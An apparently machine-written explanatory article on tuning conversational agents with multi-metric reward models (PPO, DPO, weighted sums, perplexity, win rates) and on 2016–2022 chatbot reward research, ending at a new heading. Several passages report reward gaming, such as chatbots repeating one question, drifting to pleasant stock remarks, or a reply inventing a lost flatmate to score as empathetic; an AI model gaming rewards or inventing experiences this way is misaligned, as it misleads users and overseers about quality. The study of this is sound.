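# Tuning Conversational Agents with Multi-Metric Reward Models, and Whether Higher Scores Mean More Natural Conversation

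## How conversational agents are scored and trained on scores

A conversational agent is a computer program that talks with a person in text or speech, such as a chatbot, companion app or voice assistant. The core of a current agent is a dialogue model, a language model that takes in the conversation so far and produces the next reply. It generates the reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it has calculated. The same conversation can therefore lead to many different replies, some much better than others.

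Researchers score conversational agents on several metrics because a reply can be good in one respect and bad in another. For example, it can agree with everything the agent said earlier but be cold, or be warm but untrue. Each metric is one criterion, such as consistency, empathy or trustworthiness, on which a person or a program scores a reply or a whole conversation. If a program can produce the score, developers can also train the dialogue model to raise it. A program used this way is called a reward model, and a multi-metric reward model gives a separate score for each of several metrics. Training on feedback from such a model instead of directly from people is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

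A rising score shows that the dialogue model has learned to produce responses that the scoring program scores more highly. It indicates better conversation only to the extent that the program's scores match human judgement.

### Making a reward model

Most reward models begin as ordinary language models. Developers add a small layer that converts the model's internal representation of a text into a number, then train the whole model on human judgements.

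Those judgements can be ratings. Yoshida, Mizukami and colleagues (2025), in *Training Dialogue Systems by AI Feedback for Improving Overall Dialogue Impression*, used conversations that people had rated from 0 to 10 on twelve impressions, including consistency and trust. Their reward model takes a conversation and a candidate reply and predicts the rating. Training reduces the squared error. If people gave a 7, the squared error is 4 for a prediction of 5 and 1 for a prediction of 6. This method, called regression, extends easily to many metrics. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, trained one model with five outputs, for the helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity of an assistant's answers.

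People can also compare two replies and pick one. The usual way to learn from such choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives in full. It gives each reply $y$ to a conversation $x$ a hidden score $r(x,y)$ and ties the chance of preferring one reply to the difference in scores:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

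Under the Bradley-Terry model, a reply has a 50% chance of being preferred to another with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, and an 88% chance if it leads by two. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities. Unlike a regression score of 7 out of 10, a Bradley-Terry score of 7 is therefore meaningful only when compared with the score of another reply to the same conversation.

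The cheapest option is to prompt a large language model to act as a judge (an LLM judge), which needs no new training. One much-copied prompt, which Lambert reprints, instructs the model to compare two answers, explain itself briefly and then choose A, B or a tie. A newer variety, the generative reward model, is trained to write a critique and then a score. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports a failed attempt to build one on a standard chat model and success only with a model that reasons before it answers.

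Comparing the approaches fairly is hard because ratings and choices usually come from different data. Wang and colleagues collected both for the same prompts and answers, then tested reward models trained on them on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which the model must pick the better of two answers. Regression on helpfulness alone scored 93.0, and regression on all five attributes scored 92.4. A plain Bradley-Terry model scored 91.5, and a version that gave strong preferences more weight scored 92.7. Starting that version from the regression model raised its score to 93.7. GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, scored 86.7. Ratings and choices thus performed nearly equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Prompted judges have improved since 2024, but Lambert, in an edition dated November 2026, still ranks generative reward models below dedicated ones on such tests.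 RewardBench also mixes chat with safety, mathematics and code, so a high score is weak evidence that a model can distinguish an attentive conversation from an inattentive one.

### PPO and the KL penalty

Developers can use a reward model to train a dialogue model by trial and error. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the dialogue model writes replies to conversations from a training set, and the reward model scores each reply. An update then raises the probability of the tokens in replies that scored better than expected and lowers it for those in replies that scored worse. The cycle repeats with the updated model.

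The aim is not simply the highest score. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the dialogue model in training and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the untuned model, a frozen copy from before training. The second term is the KL penalty. It measures how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. In practice each reply earns

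$$r(x,y) - \beta\big[\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Suppose a reply scores 7 and the tuned model is 100 times as likely as the untuned model to produce it. The natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6, so the score falls to 6.54 with $\beta = 0.1$ and to 2.39 with $\beta = 1$.

The penalty helps keep the dialogue model's replies similar to the text the reward model learned from. The reward model is accurate only on such text, and a dialogue model that moves far from it can produce replies that score well for reasons other than quality, a failure known as overoptimisation. The penalty also preserves variety, since without it the dialogue model could learn to give everyone the same high-scoring reply.

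PPO has a second brake, which acts on each update. For every token it maximises

$$\min\big(\rho A,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

The advantage $A$ measures how much better the outcome was than a separate value model predicted. The ratio $\rho$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the reply. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, the objective goes flat once a token with positive advantage has become 1.2 times as probable, so this batch stops raising its probability. For a token with negative advantage, the batch stops lowering the probability once the ratio falls below 0.8. This clipping limits the size of each step, but limiting how far the model moves over all the steps is the role of the KL penalty.

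### DPO: training on pairs

PPO is costly. It keeps up to four large models in play and has to generate text throughout training. Rafailov and colleagues found a way round this by solving the objective above exactly. The ideal tuned model is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

In words, it takes the untuned model's probability for each reply and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. The term $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing it would mean summing over every possible reply, which is why nobody uses this formula directly. Turned round, however, it expresses the reward through probabilities:

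$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between the rewards of two replies to the same conversation, and there $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is the loss for direct preference optimisation (DPO). Write $h(y)$ for the ratio of a reply's probability under the model in training to its probability under the untuned model, $y_c$ for the preferred reply and $y_r$ for the rejected one. Then

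$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{h(y_c)}{h(y_r)}\Big)\Big]$$

Training lowers this loss by raising the probability of the preferred reply relative to that of the rejected one. At the start, both ratios equal 1, so $\sigma$ gives 0.5. If training doubles the probability of the preferred reply and halves that of the rejected one, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the value rises only to about 0.53, so the loss still pushes strongly in the same direction. Pairs that the model still ranks in the wrong order get the largest updates.

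That formula does not include scores. Yoshida and colleagues have the dialogue model write two replies to each conversation before training begins, and the reward model scores both. The higher-scoring reply is stored as accepted and the other as rejected. The scores are not used again, so a pair scored 9 and 2 becomes the same kind of training example as a pair scored 7.1 and 7.0. DPO then trains on the stored pairs without generating new replies or using the reward model.

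This makes DPO simple and stable but also has drawbacks. Lambert points out that the loss can fall while both replies become less probable, as long as the rejected one's probability drops faster. The lost probability may then go to text that appears in neither reply. Some variants put the size of the score gap back into the loss, and others generate new pairs during training. Lambert reports that plain DPO has tended to perform slightly worse than PPO-type methods in controlled comparisons.

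### Using several metrics

A developer with twelve scores can tune a separate dialogue model on each instead of deciding how to combine them. Yoshida and colleagues did this with twelve metrics, two training methods and two starting models, for a total of 48 training runs. The design isolates the effect of each reward, but when a model is tuned for empathy, only its closeness to the untuned model can keep its consistency from slipping.

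To get one model that does well on everything, the usual recipe, as *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes it, is a weighted sum: multiply each score by a weight, with weights that are never negative and add up to one, and train on the total. The choice of weights matters a great deal. Imagine a user who writes that the flat has felt empty since a sister moved out. Reply A asks, rather plainly, when the sister left. Reply B is full of sympathy and adds that the agent once lost a flatmate too, which is false. Made-up scores out of 10 might look like this:

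| | Consistency | Empathy | Trust | Total, equal weights | Total, weights 0.5 / 0.2 / 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply A | 8 | 4 | 7 | 6.33 | 6.9 |
| Reply B | 6 | 9 | 5 | 6.67 | 6.3 |

When the metrics are weighted equally, reply B scores higher than reply A, and training pushes the agent towards inventing flatmates. Giving consistency more weight makes A score higher, even though the replies are the same.

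Fixed weights can also rule out good compromises between scores. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains this with the Pareto front, the set of outcomes where no score can rise without another falling. Suppose three candidate models score 9 and 3, 3 and 9, and 5 and 5 on empathy and consistency. The balanced model is on the front because neither of the others beats it on both scores, but no choice of weights selects it. With equal weights, it averages 5 and the others average 6. Unequal weights raise one of the others above 6 and leave the balanced model at 5. Lu and colleagues instead change the weights during training, partly because some objectives stop improving early but continue to take up training effort. In one setting on mathematics problems, this raised accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850 and made answers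 shorter and slightly clearer. They did not test the method on conversation.

A developer who can say what is unacceptable, but not how much each point of empathy is worth, may prefer a constraint. *Safe RLHF*, as summarised in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), maximises a helpfulness reward while keeping the average of a separate harm score below a limit. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) describes the standard way to solve such a problem, which gives each constrained score a multiplier. The multiplier acts as a weight that adjusts automatically, growing while the model breaks the limit and shrinking, but never below zero, while the model is within it. Of the three models above, only the balanced one would meet a floor of 4 on both metrics. Because the limit applies to an average,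 individual replies can still violate it.

With DPO, developers can also build preference pairs for each metric separately and combine them into one dataset. The speech system in *Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2026) learned from 165,700 pairs: 61,000 for intelligibility, 51,100 for the meaning of the reply, 32,000 for audio quality and 21,600 for emotion. This method sets no explicit weights, but the counts work much like weights, and emotion supplied only 13% of the pairs. Pooling also discards the size of the score differences. In the table, A scores higher on consistency and trust and B scores higher on empathy, which yields two pairs favouring A and one favouring B. A model that fitted those three pairs perfectly would favour A with a probability of two thirds, even though B's lead on empathy (5 points) is larger than A's two leads together (4). The speech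 system's data avoids one source of conflict, because both recordings in each pair for audio quality, intelligibility or emotion contain exactly the same words.

### Perplexity

Alongside the reward, researchers usually report perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a reply of $n$ tokens $r_1, \dots, r_n$ after a conversation $C$,

$$\mathrm{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(r_i \mid C, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})\Big)$$

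Perplexity is 20 if the language model gives every token a probability of one in twenty, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one in two. The review *Evaluating Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2023) explains that perplexity is used to measure fluency because fluent sentences resemble other sentences in the language more than faulty ones do.

But a predictable reply is not necessarily a natural one. "I think it's good" could follow almost anything, so a language model assigns it a high probability, while a joke or a well-remembered detail from ten turns back may raise perplexity and improve the conversation. Perplexity also depends on the model used to measure it. Yoshida and colleagues used the untuned dialogue model, so a reply counts as fluent when it resembles what that model would have written. In *Like hiking?* (2020), a study of chatbots that keep to a given persona, one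 design lowered perplexity significantly, but human judges who read 100 test examples did not find its replies significantly more fluent than those of two simpler versions.

### Four meanings of "natural"

Studies of dialogue use the word "natural" loosely. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) collected the criteria used in published evaluations and found that similar ideas had different names and that one name could cover different ideas. To measure "fluency", for example, one team asked whether a reply had correct grammar, while another asked whether it was "fluent and natural". At least four properties need to be distinguished.

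Unless another sense is named, "naturalness" here means that a reply fits the conversation, which is what Yoshida and colleagues asked their rater to judge. For example, "Yes" fits after "Have you eaten?"

*ComperDial* (2024) uses the term "humanness" for whether a reply sounds human, and phrases the question as "Do you feel like a human is responding, not a machine?" *X-Eval* (2023) uses a different term, "naturalness", for nearly the same property, which it defines as likeness to a human conversational partner. A polished paragraph with three balanced suggestions can fit the conversation and still sound like a machine wrote it.

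An engaging reply makes the user want to continue. *What makes a good conversation?* (See, Roller and colleagues, 2019) describes a study in which crowdworkers chatted with 28 versions of a chatbot and answered separate questions about qualities including engagingness and humanness. The best versions scored close to humans on engagingness but far below them on humanness. People's enjoyment of an agent is therefore poor evidence that it sounds like a person.

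In spoken systems, the voice can also sound natural. *EmpDPO* (2026) trains a speech synthesiser to stress chosen words. To score this, it used a program that predicts listeners' opinion scores, and it separately checked whether the words came out right and whether the voice matched the intended speaker. A recording can pass all three checks even if the reply makes no sense.

### Ratings, rankings and win rates

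The simplest method of human evaluation is a rating scale. Yoshida and colleagues rated naturalness from 1 ("very unnatural") to 5 ("very natural"). A 3 meant "somewhat undesirable", so an average of 2.5 is not neutral. Ratings show whether replies are good in absolute terms, but they are coarse. Wang and colleagues found that when two answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators who compared them directly still agreed on a favourite in 45.5% of cases. Similarly, in a study by See and colleagues, ratings showed no clear gain in interestingness for chatbots that used rarer words, but crowdworkers who saw two conversations side by side picked one such chatbot over the baseline 84.1% of the time.

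Comparisons and rankings bring out small differences like these, but they don't show how good the replies are in absolute terms, since the best of three bad replies still ranks first. They also have biases. Annotators for Wang and colleagues preferred the second answer in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%, perhaps partly because of the order in which they saw the answers.

Wang and colleagues gave their annotators no "equally good" option, to make them look harder. Even so, the annotators disagreed in such a way that their choices averaged out to zero in 22% of samples, which the team dropped from training. Yoshida and colleagues allowed ties when their rater ranked replies from the untuned, PPO and DPO models. Their "Win" figure is the share of cases in which a tuned model's reply ranked level with or above the untuned model's.

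Counting ties as wins can make a model look better than its opponent even when it loses more often than it wins. Say a tuned model wins 20 comparisons out of 100, ties 45 and loses 35. Its win rate is 20% if only outright wins count, 42.5% if each tie counts as half a win, and 65% if each tie counts as a full win. By the last method, the untuned model has a win rate of 80%, and two models that give identical responses would each score 100%. A reader who knows only the 65% can work out that the tuned model lost 35 comparisons, but not how many it won.

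## Hand-written rewards and controlled attributes, 2016 to 2019

### Why early neural chatbots gave dull replies

The neural chatbots of the mid-2010s were sequence-to-sequence models. An encoder network turned the user's message into a list of numbers, and a decoder network used those numbers to produce a reply one token (roughly a word) at a time. Developers trained them on millions of recorded exchanges, often film subtitles or tweets, to make the recorded replies as probable as possible. The chatbots wrote passable English, but their replies had very little content. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, asked one of them "What is your name?" Its most probable answer was "I don't know", and "My name is Robert" ranked much lower. The typical probability of a token was about 0.40 in the first answer and 0.21 in the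 second. In a test on film dialogue, four stock phrases, including "I don't know" and "Oh my god", made up 32% of the replies.

People do not talk like this; only 0.45% of the sentences in the subtitles contain "I don't know". *Teaching Machines to Converse* (2020) attributes the difference to dull replies being much alike, while interesting ones vary. Suppose 5 of 100 recorded answers to a question are "I don't know" and the other 95 are all different. A model that has learned these frequencies perfectly gives "I don't know" a probability of 5% and each other answer 1%, so a program that searches for the most probable reply will return "I don't know" every time.

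Li and colleagues left the training alone and changed how the chatbot chose among candidate replies. For a message $x$ and a reply $y$, they replaced $\log p(y\mid x)$ with

$$\log p(y\mid x) - \lambda \log p(y)$$

The new term lowers the score of replies that are probable whatever the message. The same idea, known as mutual information, can also be used to give a bonus to replies from which one could guess the message. For example, one could guess from "Twenty-five" that the message asked about age, while "I don't know" could answer almost any question. Crowdworkers compared replies to 1,000 Twitter messages and preferred those chosen with the bonus to the ordinary model's by a small but statistically significant margin. The new term also penalised fluent wording, so the model tended to pick ungrammatical replies until the team limited the penalty to the first few words.

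### Three rewards and a simulated partner

A reply can suit the message and still end the conversation. When two copies of the mutual-information chatbot talked to each other, they got stuck repeating "See you later". Li, Monroe and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dialogue Generation*, therefore wrote three formulas for rewards that took account of what would happen next, and trained a chatbot on them.

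**Ease of answering.** The team listed eight dull replies, such as "I have no idea", and used an ordinary sequence-to-sequence model to calculate how probable each would be as a response to the chatbot's reply $a$:

$$r_1 = -\frac{1}{N_S}\sum_{s\in S}\frac{1}{N_s}\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(s\mid a)$$

Here $S$ is the list, $N_S$ is its length and $N_s$ is the number of tokens in the dull reply $s$. If the tokens of the dull replies typically have a probability of 0.4, the reward is 0.92. If the probability is typically 0.1, the reward is 2.30. The team argued that the list does not have to be complete, because a chatbot that avoids these eight phrases will probably avoid similar ones.

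**Information flow.** To discourage repetition, the second formula compares the chatbot's new turn with its own previous turn. The encoder turns each into a vector, $h_{p_{i+1}}$ and $h_{p_i}$, and the reward falls as the vectors become more similar:

$$r_2 = -\log \cos\big(h_{p_i}, h_{p_{i+1}}\big)$$

The cosine is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction, which gives a reward of 0. A cosine of 0.5 gives 0.69, and a cosine of 0.1 gives 2.30.

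**Semantic coherence.** Neither formula checks whether the reply makes sense. A string of random words has little in common with the previous turn, so it can score very well on information flow. The third formula is there to stop such highly rewarded nonsense:

$$r_3 = \frac{1}{N_a}\log p_{\text{seq2seq}}(a\mid q_i,p_i) + \frac{1}{N_{q_i}}\log p^{\text{backward}}_{\text{seq2seq}}(q_i\mid a)$$

The first half is high when the reply is probable given the last two turns, $p_i$ from the chatbot and $q_i$ from its partner. The second half uses a model trained to predict messages from replies, and is high when the partner's message is easy to predict from the reply. As before, dividing by the number of tokens reduces the effect of length on the score.

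The total reward is $0.25r_1 + 0.25r_2 + 0.5r_3$. Made-up scores for two replies to "How old are you?" show what the coherence term does:

| Reply | $r_1$ | $r_2$ | $r_3$ | Total without $r_3$ | Full total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm 16. Why are you asking?" | 2.0 | 0.8 | −4.0 | 0.70 | −1.30 |
| "Purple the seldom engine" | 2.6 | 2.2 | −10.0 | 1.20 | −3.80 |

Without the third term, training would push the chatbot towards the purple engine.

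Training had three stages. The team first trained a model in the ordinary way on about 80 million pairs of subtitle lines. It then trained the model with mutual information as the reward, because a chatbot that says "I don't know" to everything produces too little variety to learn from. In the last stage, two copies of the model talked to each other, starting from an opening message given to one of them and generating five candidate replies at each turn. Conversations were two turns long at first and later up to five. The update raised or lowered the probability of each turn according to the reward for the whole conversation, so a plain question could become more likely if it led to a good answer. No person took part in these conversations, and a program selected the opening messages, keeping the 0.8 million out of 10 million that were least likely to lead to a particular dull reply.

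Human judges then compared the result with the mutual-information model, which was already less dull than an ordinary chatbot. Three judges looked at each of 500 single replies and 200 simulated conversations:

| What the judges compared | Tuned model won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reply, general quality | 40% | 36% | 24% |
| Single reply, ease of answering | 52% | 23% | 25% |
| Five-turn conversation, general quality | 72% | 12% | 16% |

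The tuned model's replies were easier to answer, as intended, but hardly better overall. The 72% for whole conversations is a much stronger result, but the same model wrote both sides of each conversation, so the figure shows that it could keep a conversation going with itself, which is easier than keeping a person interested. Simulated conversations lasted 4.48 turns on average, up from 3.40 with the mutual-information model and 2.68 with the ordinary one. These automatic results add little, because the team counted a conversation as over when an agent gave a dull reply or repeated itself, and the reward penalised nearly the same faults.

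The formulas also failed to penalize some repetition. In one conversation, the agents repeatedly asked each other's name and age and answered "Daniel" and "Twelve". $r_2$ did not penalize this loop because it compared each turn only with the same agent's previous turn, which was different. Li and colleagues concluded that a hand-written reward could not cover everything that matters in a conversation, and that ideally the rewards would come from people.

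### Helpful up to a point

Simple automatic metrics can badly misjudge a conversation, as a 2018 competition showed. *The Second Conversational Intelligence Challenge (ConvAI2)* (Dinan, Logacheva and colleagues, 2019) reports that 23 teams entered chatbots that had to play a given persona. One automatic metric, F1, measured how many words a chatbot's reply shared with a human's reply to the same message. The best team scored 19.5, but the organisers found that answering every message with "i am you to do and your is like" scored 19.6. The team that led on all three automatic metrics came second with human judges. Dinan and colleagues concluded that such metrics missed qualities of the whole conversation, such as the balance between asking and answering questions.

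See and colleagues built their 28 versions of a chatbot for the same persona task to find out how much these qualities matter. They adjusted repetition, specificity, relatedness to the user's last message, and how often the chatbot asked questions, but did not train it on a reward. Over 100 crowdworkers rated each version. Each worker chatted for six turns and then answered eight questions about repetition, interestingness, making sense, fluency, listening, inquisitiveness, humanness and engagingness. Most questions used a scale of 1 to 4, and the team corrected the scores for harsh and lenient raters.

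One way to adjust an attribute was weighted decoding, which changes the score of each possible next word while the chatbot is writing. For specificity, the team added a bonus for rare words:

$$\log P(w\mid \text{conversation and reply so far}) + k\cdot \mathrm{NIDF}(w)$$

NIDF measures how rare a word is, from 0 for the most common word to 1 for the rarest. With the weight $k$ at 4, the rarest word is scored as if it were about 55 times as probable. With $k$ at 10, the factor is about 22,000.

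In the team's example, a user says that they are studying law. With no bonus, the chatbot answers "That sounds like a lot of fun!" At a weight of 3, it adds "How long have you been studying?", which is a clear improvement. At 7, it claims to have "majored in practising my spiritual full time philosophy test", and at 10 it produces fragments such as "Merna jean isa paino". Crowdworkers' scores for engagingness also rose and then fell, from 2.82 with no bonus to 2.96 at a weight of 4 and 2.39 at 8. Fluency scores at the same settings fell from 3.53 to 3.45 and then 2.54, so the bonus was already making replies slightly less fluent at the weight people found most engaging.

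The alternative, conditional training, had a milder effect on the replies. The team labelled each reply in the training data with its level of specificity and trained the model to write replies that matched a given label. Even at a high specificity setting, the model gave the law student a sensible answer, "That sounds like a rewarding career!" But the model sometimes failed to learn to follow a label, especially when the label described how the reply related to the message.

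### Enjoyable without seeming human

The same controls affected engagingness and humanness differently. For engagingness, workers said how much they had enjoyed the chat. For humanness, they said whether they thought their partner was a bot or a person. All the adjusted chatbots below include some control of repetition:

| Partner | Engagingness | Humanness |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 3.04 | 3.35 |
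| Unadjusted chatbot | 2.29 | 1.71 |
| Repetition control only | 2.82 | 2.40 |
| Rare words, weight 4 | 2.96 | 2.44 |
| Rare words, weight 8 | 2.39 | 1.80 |
| Questions in 2% of replies | 2.84 | 2.46 |
| Questions in 66% of replies | 2.99 | 2.35 |
| Questions in 99.5% of replies | 2.74 | 2.19 |
| Stricter repetition control | 2.97 | 2.62 |

Repetition was by far the biggest problem. In the unadjusted chatbot's replies, 47% of word pairs had already appeared in its earlier turns, compared with about 5% in human conversations. Removing nearly all of the repetition closed 71% of the gap to humans on engagingness but only 42% of the gap on humanness. Making the chatbot ask a question in 66% of its replies then made it almost as engaging as a person, but it seemed slightly less human than the version that hardly asked any. People in the recorded conversations asked questions in 29% of their turns.

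The scores have standard deviations of about 0.1, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Even the best version reached only 2.62 on humanness. The persona task asks strangers to get to know each other, which probably makes constant questions more welcome than they would be elsewhere. Only 11.9% of workers said that the chatbot with a question in nearly every reply asked too many.

After reading 100 examples, the researchers expected a moderate setting of the relatedness control to make the chatbot a better listener. Crowdworkers rated it slightly worse at listening than the version without the control (3.13 against 3.21), perhaps because its replies made less sense. Researchers can pick the wrong setting if they rely on their own reading of a sample.

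### From measurements to rewards

Saleh, Jaques and colleagues (2019), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, used measurements like these as rewards to train a chatbot. They penalised repetition, using the measure from See and colleagues, and rewarded positive sentiment, questions, similarity to the user's message and low toxicity. The chatbot trained by talking to a fixed copy of itself, and 100 crowdworkers then chatted with the trained versions.

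When trained on the question reward with a simple method that adjusted one word at a time, the chatbot quickly learned to ask a single question over and over. Its quality rating of 2.39 out of 7 was the lowest of the ten chatbots trained on one reward each. A method that also adjusted the plan for the whole reply produced the highest rating, 3.27, with the same reward. Whether a reward helps therefore depends partly on the training method.

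The team hoped that combining all five rewards would make them harder to exploit. Workers gave the untuned model a total of 14.27 out of 28 for quality, fluency, diversity and relevance. With the combined reward, the word-by-word method scored 13.84 and the whole-reply method scored 14.49. Training clearly improved what the formulas measured, but the largest gain in the workers' ratings was 0.22 points.

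### Learning from users' reactions

Other researchers looked for the reward in the user's side of the conversation. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2019), in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog*, put more than 40 chatbots online and recorded 14,232 exchanges with people. They then calculated rewards from the records:

- **Sentiment:** a program that predicts emojis estimated how positive the user's words were. A further reward went to conversations in which the mood improved.
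- **Engagement:** longer conversations and longer user messages earned more.
- **Laughter:** the program counted the number of times the user typed "ha".
- **The chatbot's own behaviour:** replies earned more if they asked a question or were close in meaning to the user's message.

The total reward was a weighted sum, with weights between 0.12 and 0.16. The chatbot could earn the reward for questions by itself, since asking a question is not a user reaction.

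Learning from recorded chats is safer than letting a chatbot experiment on people, but it leaves the chatbot unable to correct some of its errors. The training method, Q-learning, estimates how much future reward will follow from each possible next word, and the chatbot had 20,000 words to choose from. The estimates are mostly noise for choices that rarely occur in the records, so the word with the highest estimate tends to be the one whose reward is most overestimated. A chatbot that learns only from records can't correct that estimate by trying the word and getting a poor reaction, as one practising live would.

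The team's main remedy was a KL penalty, equivalent to $\beta = 2$ in the objective given earlier, which kept the chatbot close to a language model trained on ordinary conversations. Without it, the chatbot asked a question in every turn and used all 30 tokens it was allowed, with lines such as "where did you say to me?" The penalised chatbot wrote recognisable English and became more polite and cheerful, apparently because people had reacted well to that tone in the recorded chats.

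Ninety crowdworkers held live conversations with the chatbots and rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness and empathy, each from 1 to 7. The best version with the KL penalty scored a total of 14.67 out of 35, compared with 11.91 for basic Q-learning. Fluency rose from 2.36 to 3.73, but quality remained poor, rising only from 1.87 to 2.33.

The team also trained separate chatbots on single rewards. The one trained on sentiment had the best total score, 15.40. The one trained on laughter had a quality score of just 1.96 and became more supportive and cheerful rather than funnier. The one trained on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes had a moderate total of 13.00, because people voted too rarely to provide much training data.

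None of these figures shows whether training was worth doing in the first place. Compared with the untuned model, the tuned chatbots drew better reactions from users but did not get better quality ratings, a result that Jaques and colleagues reported in a footnote. It became much clearer in a follow-up by Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, with about three times as much data and 80 new raters:

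| | Quality | Diversity | Total of five ratings | User reactions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 2.65 | 4.05 | 16.03 | −0.04 |
| Tuned, standard Q-learning with KL penalty | 2.23 | 2.65 | 12.18 | 0.10 |
| Tuned, softer Q-learning with KL penalty | 1.98 | 2.30 | 11.30 | 0.25 |

The last column shows reactions such as positive sentiment and laughter, in standard deviations from the average. The chatbot that drew the warmest reactions had the lowest total rating of the three, with diversity falling most. The team suspected that the chatbots had settled on a narrow range of pleasant remarks that earned high rewards in the records. That would also explain why the best chatbot trained on a single reward was the one trained only to avoid repetition. Its total of 15.48 was close to the untuned model's but no higher.

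A user may reply kindly to a kind remark and still find the conversation monotonous. Users' real reactions reflected how pleasant each moment was more than how good the conversation was overall.

### What survives in current training

The KL penalty passed almost directly into modern practice. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) cite the work of Jaques and colleagues as the model for their penalty. They combined it with PPO and a reward model trained on people's choices among four texts, which is essentially the PPO recipe still in use. When they rewarded a model for positive sentiment and let it move further from the original, it earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text. The strength of the penalty controls the balance between reward and naturalness, but the penalty does not remove the tradeoff.

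Developers also still combine several scores in a weighted sum, although they now have alternatives such as weights that change during training. The first half of $r_3$, the coherence term, is the negative logarithm of perplexity. Developers still use perplexity, but now usually to check the result instead of as part of the reward.

Learned reward models have largely replaced hand-written formulas for good conversation. A list of eight dull phrases misses any others, and a count of "ha" includes polite laughter as well as real amusement. Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 human comparisons to train a reward model for a simple style, such as vivid description. Unlike these formulas, user reactions returned as a training signal once chatbots had millions of users.

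## Learned rewards for separate criteria and the limits of optimising them, 2020 to 2024

A reward model trained on people's choices between replies gives a single score, which doesn't show whether people chose a reply because it was kinder, more accurate or just longer. In 2022 and 2023, some teams therefore asked people to judge replies on separate criteria and trained reward models to predict those judgements. Others measured how far training could raise reward model scores before the replies got worse.

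### One rule at a time

Sparrow was a DeepMind chatbot for answering factual questions. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) broke their goals for it into 23 short rules. Some rules were about harm ("Do not make statements which are threatening"), others about accuracy ("Do not offer financial advice") or basic helpfulness, such as staying on topic.

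Some raters' tasks were to read an unfinished conversation and pick the best of several possible next turns. In other tasks, raters received a single rule, tried to make the chatbot break it, and then judged whether it had. The team trained a preference model on the choices and a rule model on the judgements. The rule model takes in a conversation and the wording of one rule, and estimates the probability that the chatbot broke that rule, so a single model can give 23 separate scores, one for each rule.

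Sparrow used the scores both during training and afterwards. In a live conversation, it wrote eight candidate replies, half of them with the help of web searches, and showed the user the one with the highest value of

$$R = \frac{e^{p}}{e^{p}+e^{\bar p}}\Big(\prod_{i=1}^{n} f_i\Big)^{1/n}$$

Here $p$ is the reply's preference score, $\bar p$ is the average preference score, and $f_i$ is the estimated probability that the reply follows rule $i$. The fraction is 0.5 for a reply with an average preference score and 0.73 for a reply one point above average. The other factor is the geometric mean of the rule scores. A single very low score lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average, but still not by much. If a reply is certain to follow 22 rules and has a 1% chance of following the last, the factor is 0.82. With a preference score one point above average, that reply gets 0.60, while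 a reply with an average preference score that is certain to follow every rule gets 0.50.

In training, the reward was the preference score plus the unweighted average of the rule scores, plus small terms for valid and concise replies. The preference and rule scores had different ranges, so the team first rescaled each by its running mean and standard deviation. This rescaling is a choice of weights, because it makes a typical difference in preference score count as much as a typical difference in rule score.

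When raters tried to make the finished chatbot break a rule, they succeeded in 8% of conversations. Raters also preferred its replies to those of versions without this training. Training on the preference score alone had made raters like the replies more but had also increased rule-breaking, which a single score for overall preference would have hidden. Compliance with some rules didn't improve, including those against stereotypes, insults and medical advice. The team had collected less data on these rules to protect raters' well-being. Many of the people who picked their favourite replies had also never done the rule task and may not have noticed violations.

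Sparrow's rules also conflict with one meaning of "natural". One forbids the chatbot to claim preferences, feelings or opinions, and another forbids it to pretend to be human. A chatbot that follows both may be more honest, but it will probably sound less like a person.

### Scoring each sentence

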